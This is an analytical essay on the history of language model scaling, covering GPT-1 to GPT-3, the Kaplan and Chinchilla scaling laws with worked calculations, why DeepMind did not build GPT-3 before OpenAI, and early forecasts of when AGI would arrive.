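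One of Branwen's examples shows that, beyond this point, better understanding lowers the error only slightly. In a sentence of about 70 characters, Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that has learned nothing about names would give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit of error, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but the model's score would hardly change. Letting a dead character speak would raise the error even less.

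The pressure towards understanding is therefore faint, and Branwen suggests that training responds to it only when the model and the data are large enough. A small network does best by memorising, because it can store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. Internet-sized text contains too many sums to store, so at some point the procedure takes less space than the list and training favours it. With enough varied tasks in the text, training can likewise favour a general skill of picking up new tasks over separate solutions for each.

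This would explain why researchers who worked with small models saw nothing similar. The claim is easier to make after GPT-3 than before it, and Branwen offers it as a suggestion. Researchers still debate the question.

Branwen's doubts about text prediction before GPT-3 went beyond how much text or how large a model it might need. Theorists have invented plenty of methods that solve every problem in principle but are useless in practice, such as AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg's theoretical work. There was no reason in the argument for text prediction to think it was different. Abstraction might also need a different design, in which case existing networks would level off at a mediocre error however long they trained. The small character-predicting networks that hobbyists had enjoyed training had not revolutionised anything.

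Amodei had a related worry as late as 2023. He told Patel that if scaling stopped working for some reason other than the architecture, he would suspect the training objective. He reasoned that programming at a high level depends on a few rare pieces of text, but training concentrates on whatever accounts for the most bits, so the signal from those pieces could be lost in the noise. He did not expect this to happen, but if it did, he would turn to some form of reinforcement learning.

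### From the sentiment neuron to GPT-3

The evidence came from four models that OpenAI built, each far more ambitious than the last.

| Model | Size | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment network, April 2017 | 4,096 units in one layer | 82 million Amazon reviews |
| GPT-1, June 2018 | 117 million parameters | About 7,000 unpublished books |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 million web pages |
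| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia |

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, though they had not trained it to identify sentiment. A simple classifier that used the network's internal state beat the best earlier result on a standard test of film reviews, and it needed far fewer labelled examples than usual. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

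The researchers said this surprised them. It makes sense in hindsight, because satisfied and angry customers use different words, so a model that can distinguish them can better predict what they write. The result covered only one property of one kind of text, but it was the first clear sign at OpenAI that prediction could teach a network something its designers had not asked for.

GPT-1, which Radford also led, used a transformer instead of a recurrent network and trained on books instead of reviews. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little more on labelled examples of each task. It beat the best existing systems on nine of twelve language tasks. This result convinced Amodei that text prediction was "halfway to everywhere", because a model that had learned only to predict text could, with a little more training, translate or work through a logic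 test.

GPT-2 was about 13 times as large as GPT-1. OpenAI trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points from other users as a rough sign that somebody had found the page useful. Amodei told Patel that the breadth of this data was crucial. A model that improved on a narrow collection of stories did not improve much on other kinds of text, and models began to generalise well only when OpenAI trained them on a wide sample of the internet.

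GPT-2 could attempt tasks without any fine-tuning. Amodei remembers that if someone gave it a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers. It did this badly, but it had never seen that exact exercise. It was weak on formal tests, scoring only 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

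Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described the training of GPT-3 as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the method behind GPT-2, with a larger model, more varied text and longer training. Each increase in the size of language models had brought improvements, so they tested the hypothesis that the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt would also grow with size.

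The researchers tested the hypothesis under three conditions. The model was given only an instruction, one worked example, or usually between 10 and 100 examples. They did not adjust any parameters between tasks, so the model could learn about a task only by reading. They also trained seven smaller models, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, for comparison.

On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 from an instruction alone and 85 with several examples. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent from an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. The last score matched or exceeded those of the best systems that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an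 invented word correctly after seeing it defined once.

Larger models tended to benefit more from examples, as the hypothesis implied. GPT-3 still did poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tests. Brown and colleagues also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text. They found that leaks had little effect on most test results, and they flagged or dropped the results they did not trust.

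They had expected the improvement to continue. Branwen was more surprised. The performance of other organisations' models, which had up to 17 billion parameters, had led Branwen to think that the gains were starting to tail off and that further scaling would be hard to justify at around 100 billion. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the gains had not slowed. Amodei was so surprised by how much of "the essence of language" GPT-3 seemed to have captured that he doubted whether more scale was the best next step.

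### The scaling law and a worked example

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave OpenAI a reason to expect such a result four months before GPT-3. The researchers measured loss, the error that training tries to reduce. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text.

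If the model gave the right token a probability of one in ten, the loss on that token is 3.3 bits (using base-2 logarithms) or 2.3 nats (using natural logarithms). Kaplan and colleagues used nats.

They trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in compute, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed amount always multiplies the loss by a fixed amount. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the fit was:

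L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponent for compute was smaller, at about 0.05. A team at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, but Kaplan and colleagues covered a much wider range for transformers and used the curves to recommend what to build.

OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a transformer's shape hardly mattered. With the number of parameters held fixed, the loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3 per cent of that of one with 48 narrower layers. This suggested that small improvements in design would bring little progress. This comparison covered only transformers, however, and Amodei has said that an older recurrent design would have given a different slope on the scaling curve, so inventing the transformer still mattered.

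Their advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, since extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. But the error from stopping training early shrinks so quickly that a small increase in training steps removes most of it, and the remaining compute lowers the loss more if it is used for a larger model. DeepMind researchers corrected the advice in 2022.

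Brown and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the GPT-3 family. With C as compute in petaflop/s-days, the fit is:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

| Compute | C | Loss in nats per token | About as uncertain as a choice among |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 5.7 equally likely tokens |
| 10 times more | 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 100 times more | 364,000 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times more | 3.64 million | 1.24 | 3.5 |

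Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, a cut of about 10 per cent. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much compute. The returns are steeply diminishing but very regular. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues published before GPT-3 existed predicts a loss of 1.76 for the same compute, against 1.73 from the later fit. The closeness is partly luck, because the two teams used different text, but the earlier formula was being extrapolated well beyond the largest model it was fitted to.

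Branwen gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and writes that GPT-3 roughly halved it, but the 3.3 is in bits and GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by about a quarter. Branwen then asked what another 30 per cent would bring, if 50 per cent had brought so much. With the units corrected, the two cuts are about the same size, which strengthens the question.

A loss per token also has to be converted to compare it with the figures per character. Kaplan and colleagues' text had about 4.3 characters per token, so 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, already slightly below the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people. GPT-3 was plainly not reasoning like a person, so something in the comparison is wrong.

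The human figures come from guessing experiments on other text, and the estimates vary widely. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Branwen, using a different test, guessed that GPT-3 still had about twice the error of a human. Nobody knew where human performance lay on the curve, so nobody could use the curve to forecast when a model would reach that level.

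Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to break down eventually. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Two of their formulas also conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7 nats, where the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They warned that this point could be off by a factor of ten either way, and conjectured that it might be where a model had extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 came close to it. The last row of the table lies hundreds of times beyond it, so that row only extends the fitted line and is not a forecast that Kaplan and colleagues would have endorsed.

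### Why a loss forecast does not list abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have shown what GPT-3 could do. Kaplan and colleagues compared falling loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies drive it. They warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. Amodei compared the loss to average weather, which is predictable, and a particular ability to the weather on a particular day. When he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he could not have predicted at what model size arithmetic or programming would appear.

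He gave Patel an example of how both things can be true. As models grow, the probability they give to the right answer to a sum might climb from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand and then to one in a thousand. The improvement is steady, but the score on a test that marks answers only as right or wrong stays flat until the right answer becomes the most likely one, then rises sharply.

Branwen reported that nobody was on record predicting the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Six months after GPT-3 came out, almost no researcher would say which abilities a trillion-parameter model would have. People who trusted the scaling law had good reason to expect a better model, but they couldn't tell from the law whether it would be able to translate poetry or write software.

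### Whether anyone said that scale alone would suffice

OpenAI came closest to an outright promise in a July 2019 press announcement. Announcing Microsoft's investment, it described a joint computing platform that "will scale to AGI". The phrase was about hardware, and OpenAI did not specify in it which methods would run on the platform.

OpenAI's staff were optimistic about AGI but divided on how to reach it. In February 2020 Hao reported that they voted every year on when it would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. Amodei described the research strategy to Hao as a portfolio of bets. The language team was betting that a system could learn a great deal about the world from text alone, while the robotics team thought intelligence needed a body. He said that even some people at OpenAI had been sceptical of the pure language approach before GPT-2.

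Amodei told Patel that he also had doubts in 2020. He expected further scaling to keep working but wondered whether it was the most efficient path. He thought the way forward might be to scale a different objective, by giving a model like GPT-3 as much reinforcement learning as pretraining.

The technical papers were more careful than the interviews. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that larger models would continue to perform better, but left open whether a lower loss would translate into better performance on useful tasks. Brown and colleagues, who included Sutskever and Amodei, wrote that larger models "may offer a way forward". In their discussion of limitations, they wrote that scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits and require adding a different approach. Among their reasons were that the training objective treats every token as equally important and that a model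 trained only on text lacks experience of the physical world, which is close to Hassabis's worry about grounding. They suggested learning goals from people, adding reinforcement learning, and training on images as well as text.

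## How far the two laboratories really differed, and why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers suggested that text prediction would need help from reinforcement learning and images, both of which DeepMind had favoured from the start. The two laboratories also had people in common. Sutskever, while he was at Google, co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo paper with Hassabis. "The DeepMind view" and "the OpenAI view" are convenient names, but they are fair only if the laboratories differed in how much compute they would use, whether they built agents, or how seriously they took language, and only the difference over language was clear.

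### Which laboratory used more compute

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the computation used to train well-known AI systems since AlexNet. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, and the largest run, for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet's. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* lists AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor as the first models trained with more than 10^23 operations, over ten times more than any earlier model.

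OpenAI's largest training run before GPT-3 was also for a game-playing system, OpenAI Five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) put its training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

| System | Laboratory | Task | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2013 | DeepMind | Atari games | 0.00003 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | DeepMind | Go | about 1,860 |
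| GPT-1, 2018 | OpenAI | Text | about 1 |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | OpenAI | Dota 2 | 770 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI | Text | 3,640 |

The figure for GPT-1 is a rough calculation. OpenAI reported that pretraining took a month on eight graphics chips, and the calculation assumes that each chip ran at a third of a peak speed of 12 trillion operations a second.

DeepMind's training compute grew nearly 70 million times between DQN and AlphaGo Zero, in about four years. GPT-3 came two and a half years later and used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That difference is within the margin of error, since Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. If the trend in their chart for OpenAI had continued, the record would have grown about 500-fold in that time, so GPT-3 was a modest run by comparison.

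Hassabis had also cared about compute for years. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, he chose Google over Musk as DeepMind's buyer mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute.

The laboratories did use their compute differently. AlphaGo Zero had about 46 million parameters, counting from its published design. GPT-3 had nearly 4,000 times as many but used only twice the compute. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own data by playing millions of games against itself, running its network many times before each move, and most of its compute went into playing those games. GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written, so OpenAI could use nearly all its compute to train a much larger network. DeepMind had therefore tested what happens when a learner gets a huge amount of experience, but not the central claim of the scaling view, that new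 abilities appear when the network itself becomes huge.

OpenAI also recognised that progress depended on more than compute. Amodei and Hernandez listed algorithms and data alongside it as drivers of progress, and wrote that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms". *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which OpenAI published in 2020 in the same month as GPT-3, estimates that the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, and that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less about a year later. It also suggests that scaling up DQN until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. Someone at DeepMind could have cited all of this as a reason to look for new algorithms.

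### OpenAI's bet on agents

For its first few years OpenAI worked on reinforcement learning at least as much as on language. In April 2016 it released Gym, a collection of standard environments for testing learning agents. That December it released Universe, which let an agent operate games and websites through a virtual screen, keyboard and mouse. In 2018 its researchers trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a requested position, and in 2019 they had the hand manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Like DeepMind, OpenAI was interested in self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* reported that OpenAI expected self-play to have a major role in training future AI.

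OpenAI Five was the largest of these projects. Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each team tries to destroy the other's base and can see only part of the map. Over a match of about 45 minutes, the system made roughly 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Five copies of one network controlled the five characters. The system played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.

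To build OpenAI Five, the researchers used a known learning algorithm and a known kind of recurrent network, and wrote that "the key ingredient" was to scale existing systems to unprecedented levels. The network was about 20 times as large as AlphaGo's and was trained on up to 1,536 graphics chips. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, though nearly half of those wins came when human players abandoned the match.

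This bet on scale also relied on human design. Staff who knew the game chose extra rewards, such as rewards for collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues considered important for successful training. They wrote rules by hand for some decisions, such as the order in which characters bought items. The system could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Over ten months the team also modified the network more than twenty times, without restarting training, as the game and their own design changed.

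The language project was tiny compared with the Dota 2 project. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018 and began the main training run of OpenAI Five at the end of the same month. OpenAI Five's network had 159 million parameters to GPT-1's 117 million, and it used roughly 800 times as much compute. The Dota 2 paper lists 25 authors and the GPT-1 paper lists four: Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever. Salimans and Sutskever are on both lists. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), had six authors. Author lists are a crude measure of effort, but judging by its people and chips, OpenAI in the summer of 2018 looked like a laboratory that built agents.

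From 2016 to 2018 OpenAI bet on agents, as DeepMind did, and a few people at OpenAI also had a text project that worked unusually well. Describing OpenAI in those years as the laboratory that bet on text is therefore misleading.

### What DeepMind published on language before 2020

DeepMind had capable language researchers from 2014, when Google bought Dark Blue Labs, an Oxford start-up, and its founders joined DeepMind. Their first well-known result was a 2015 paper, *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, whose co-authors included Suleyman. The researchers took news stories that came with bullet-point summaries, deleted a name from each point, and trained networks to work out the missing name from the story. They got about a million questions this way without paying anyone to write them.

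In 2017 Hassabis co-authored *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*. The researchers put an agent in a virtual room, gave it written instructions to find a particular object, and rewarded it for reaching the right one. The agent learned what the words meant by acting on them. One would expect this kind of language research from someone who worried about grounding.

Another DeepMind paper from 2017, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, could have come from the other camp. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom carefully tuned an old type of recurrent network and found that it beat newer, cleverer designs. Amodei had drawn a similar lesson from speech recognition at Baidu. The paper showed that much of the apparent progress from new designs came from poor tuning, but it used small networks and small collections of text, so it didn't test the effect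 of scale.

In January 2019, a month before GPT-2, Dani Yogatama and colleagues at DeepMind published *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*. They wanted models that could reuse what they had learned about language to pick up new tasks quickly, which is close to what GPT-3 later did. They tested the best pretrained models of the time and found that these still needed many examples to learn a new task and tended to forget old ones. Their evidence was sound, but the models they tested were small by the standards of a year later.

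That November, Jack Rae and colleagues published the Compressive Transformer, a language model that condenses its older memories instead of discarding them, and tested it on a collection of old books. This fits DeepMind's programme of finding a missing ability, here long-term memory, and building a component for it. Rae later led the work on DeepMind's first very large language model.

None of these papers tested what one large model could do after training on a broad sample of the internet. DeepMind studied language models for years without making them central to its plans, and *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's biography, reaches the same judgement about Google as a whole. The laboratories' names are therefore fair shorthand for the work their leaders gave the largest budgets around 2020, but a poor guide to what any particular researcher believed or to OpenAI's priorities two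 years earlier.

### Belief

DeepMind had the chips, the language researchers and, through Google, the inventors of the transformer. In July 2020 someone asked Branwen online why Google and DeepMind had not already trained models like GPT-3 privately. Branwen replied that they did not believe in scaling the way Sutskever and Amodei did, and that DeepMind's brain-inspired programme would probably take another decade or two. He said DeepMind would spend heavily on a design once someone had shown that it scaled on a particular problem, as with AlphaZero, but would not stake everything on scale in advance.

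Mallaby, who unlike Branwen had access to Hassabis, reports something similar. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, he writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The remark makes most sense as a complaint about using compute in place of ideas. They can hardly have been objecting to the amount of compute, since DeepMind itself had done the largest run so far.

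The most direct evidence is that Hassabis told Mallaby he would have expected a model trained on the whole internet to be pathetic. He said this years later, but he was admitting a mistake, which people seldom make up.

The beliefs of DeepMind's leaders do not fully explain why it did not build GPT-3. DeepMind had hundreds of researchers, and some of them worked on language models every day. GPT-2 had been public for more than a year before GPT-3, and OpenAI published its scaling law in January 2020. Anyone at DeepMind who believed in scaling could have read about both and asked for a large budget. If nobody asked, or somebody asked and did not get it, there must have been reasons besides what Hassabis thought.

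### Organisation and incentives

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, gives several reasons. GPT-3 did not "solve" anything in the way that AlphaGo solved Go. Nobody could know in advance how long to train it before it would start to count, and tests of question answering did not capture what was impressive about it. Few of the people who built it had the usual academic record in machine learning, because much of the work resembled building large distributed software systems.

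On this account, DeepMind valued papers in the most prestigious journals and conferences, where reviewers often reject engineering work for lack of novelty. A proposal there to spend millions of dollars making an existing model a hundred times larger would have had no clear target and might not have led to a publication. OpenAI had more reason to take the risk because many people in 2019 thought it lacked a clear focus, and it had something to prove.

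This explains better than the appeal to belief does why a believer inside DeepMind might have struggled. It also fits DeepMind's record, since Atari, Go and protein folding all came with a score and an obvious moment of victory. The essay is less convincing on risk and engineering culture. It stresses how risky GPT-3 was for OpenAI, but the same project would have been far less risky for DeepMind. And engineering culture cannot have been enough to produce GPT-3. By then Nvidia had built a model with 8.3 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. These companies had excellent engineers and no particular need to publish in *Nature*, but they did not attempt 175 billion either.

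### Money

The third explanation is that the two laboratories were in different positions. OpenAI had far fewer people than DeepMind and no parent company with Google's income. Branwen argued that it could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's methods and would have remained minor if it had tried, so it risked little by betting on scaling. DeepMind had secure funding and was willing to wait years for results, so it could refine its ideas slowly.

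OpenAI did eventually concentrate its money, but only late. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told the Financial Times in 2019 that it expected to spend all of Microsoft's $1 billion investment by 2025 on a system able to run "a human brain-sized AI model", as VentureBeat later recounted. In 2018 OpenAI was still paying for agents, robots and language models together, and as late as 2020 Amodei described its strategy to Hao as a portfolio of bets. It moved from GPT-1 to GPT-2 to GPT-3 in stages, and each success made the next, more expensive step easier to justify.

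Money seems the weakest of the three explanations for what DeepMind did. A shortage of money can make a laboratory choose one large bet, but having plenty doesn't stop it from making a small one. Outside estimates put the compute for GPT-3 in the low millions of dollars, and by 2019 DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Even a director who gave scaling a 10 per cent chance of leading to general intelligence should have paid for the experiment. Secure funding explains why DeepMind felt no urgency, but not why such a cheap experiment looked unattractive.

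### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be DeepMind's internal records from 2018 to mid-2020, which would show whether anyone proposed training a very large language model and how managers replied. If managers refused because they thought text could not teach a machine about the world, that would suggest that DeepMind's beliefs explain the decision. If they asked what benchmark the model would beat or what paper would come out of it, that would suggest that incentives do. If nobody proposed one, interviews with the language researchers would have to establish whether they doubted the idea or expected a refusal.

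Records of how DeepMind divided its compute would help too. If the language team had asked for thousands of petaflop/s-days and received ten, while game-playing projects that needed similar compute went ahead, that would suggest a judgement about language specifically, since both kinds of project used the same chips.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and DeepMind trained its own larger model around the end of that year. DeepMind's funding hardly changed in those months, so funding cannot account for the switch, and its research culture can't have changed much either. The evidence about scale had changed, which suggests that doubt about scaling had been the main obstacle. This is not decisive, because GPT-3 also changed the incentives. It gave other laboratories published scores to beat, which made a large language model look much more like a DeepMind project. A DeepMind plan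 for a large language model from before May 2020 would show that the laboratory was already changing course before GPT-3 provided either the evidence or the scores.

On present evidence, the main reason DeepMind did not build GPT-3 was probably its leaders' beliefs about scaling. This explanation best fits Hassabis's testimony, the low cost of the experiment and the failure of several differently organised companies to try it. Incentives help to explain why nobody lower down at DeepMind tested those beliefs.

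### Gopher

DeepMind announced its large model, Gopher, in December 2021, a year after training it. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) described a transformer with 280 billion parameters and five smaller models for comparison, the smallest with 44 million. DeepMind trained all six on 300 billion tokens from a filtered collection of web pages, books, news and computer code. They used the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, with two small modifications.

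They tested the models on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best published result from other language models on about 81 per cent of the 124 tasks that had one. Larger models did much better at reading comprehension, checking facts and identifying toxic language, but gained less in logic and mathematics. They were also more likely to respond to a toxic prompt with toxic text.

Hassabis co-wrote the paper, as did Geoffrey Irving, who had come to DeepMind from OpenAI. It opens by stating that natural language communication is "core to intelligence", a striking change from DeepMind's original business plan. To explain why predicting text might lead to intelligence, Rae and colleagues cite, among others, a 2007 paper by Legg and Hutter, so DeepMind had had part of the theoretical case for text prediction since it was founded.

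Branwen wrote in 2022 that DeepMind had moved enormously towards scaling since GPT-3, and fairly quickly, judging by when it apparently started Gopher.

### How Chinchilla corrected the scaling rule

By then DeepMind had found a mistake in the advice that the whole field was following. The compute needed to train a transformer is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter when it reads a token, and training needs about three times that in total. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. On a fixed budget, then, doubling the size of a model halves the text it can read, and a laboratory has to choose where to strike the balance.

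Kaplan and colleagues' rule was to use ten times the computing power to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the text. Other developers followed it, or at least copied GPT-3, which had the same effect. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, as was Gopher. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

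Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model's size and its training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times more compute should make each about 3.2 times larger. Suppose a laboratory has a good model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, and its compute budget rises a hundredfold. Under the old rule it would train a model with about 30 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens, while under the new one it would train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens.

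The old rule went wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. Training adjusts a network in steps, which engineers usually shrink towards the end of a run so that the network can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule of shrinking steps for all their models, and treated the loss at intermediate points as if it were the final loss of a shorter run. The steps were still large at those points, so the loss was higher than a properly planned short run would have reached. This made it seem that even small budgets needed a lot of text, and hence that the amount of text needed to grow only slowly as budgets rose. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues used, and the best balance between model size and text shifts slightly with scale.

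The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways. The easiest to follow used nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that every run used the same compute. The loss was high for very small models, which could not make use of all their text, and for very large ones, which were trained on too little. It was lowest at a size in between. As the compute budget C grew, the best size grew in proportion to C^0.49 and the best amount of text in proportion to C^0.51, which is close to an equal split.

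Another of the three methods fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term represents the part of text that no model could predict. The second is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. Putting in the actual sizes shows how large each penalty was for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
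|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The losses are in nats per token on DeepMind's own text, so they cannot be compared with the 1.73 that OpenAI's fit gave for GPT-3. By this formula, Gopher's extra 105 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.01. Gopher's text penalty was nearly five times its size penalty, so more text was the obvious remedy.

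The researchers then tested the prediction at full scale with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the training compute as 5.63 × 10^23 operations, or about 6,500 petaflop/s-days, for Chinchilla and 5.46 × 10^23 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla needed less compute to run as well, roughly a quarter of Gopher's for each word, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

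Later researchers have found small flaws in the Chinchilla analysis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recalculates the sizes of DeepMind's smaller models from their published designs and finds that many of the reported parameter counts are 5 to 7 per cent too high by the standard formula. An error of nearly the same percentage in every model would slightly change the recommended model size, but would barely affect the finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

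Developers now often summarise the result as 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which DeepMind trained Chinchilla. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Running a model for millions of expected users also costs money, so many developers train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends.

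## Who anticipated language model progress

By 2022 DeepMind and OpenAI were both training large transformers on internet text, and people at both laboratories had earlier written things that seemed to foresee this. Several researchers at Google and Baidu, a roboticist writing in 1998, and the 352 machine learning researchers who answered a survey in 2016 had also made predictions that seemed to foresee it. But they had foreseen different things, some much harder to foresee than others.

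### What counts as anticipation

Someone could have anticipated language models in at least six ways, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Expecting neural networks to win. This was a bold opinion in 2010, but it left almost everything about language models open.
- Giving a date for some level of machine ability. A date can be wrong, so it is worth more than an opinion, but a person can get the date right while picturing the wrong kind of machine.
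- Naming text prediction as the route.
- Naming abilities, such as writing a school essay or answering questions about a passage.
- Forecasting a quantity, such as how much a model's error will fall if its builders use ten times more compute.
- Spending money on the forecast. Someone who pays for a large training run before knowing the result loses something by being wrong.

The order is only rough, because a person can manage a hard item and miss an easy one.

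The evidence also has to be a public, dated document. People remember their good guesses better than their bad ones, and everyone discussed here has been interviewed since ChatGPT came out. This rule excludes Amodei's 2017 memo on the "big blob of compute", which isn't public. It disadvantages people who were right in private, but outsiders have no other way to tell foresight from hindsight.

### Legg's dates

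On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. He gave a log-normal distribution with a mode (the single most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing crazy like a nuclear war happened. This is a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right, so his forecast allowed for AGI arriving decades after 2025.

Those two numbers determine the whole curve. Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's most likely wait for human-level AGI was 13 years and his average wait was 16. The curve that fits has a median of just under 15 years, so he was in effect giving even odds that it would exist by around the end of 2026. The curve puts 80 per cent of the probability between 2021 and 2036.

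In an interview earlier in 2011, he gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. These dates nearly match the curve in the middle but differ from it by 14 years at the late end. He seems to have had a firm idea of the most likely date but a much vaguer one of how far off it might be.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036. Shulman objected in the comments that so narrow a range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing all three, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. This was a weak defence, but his forecast has held up much better than the alternatives. When the AI researcher Katja Grace and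 her co-authors surveyed the field in 2016, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061.

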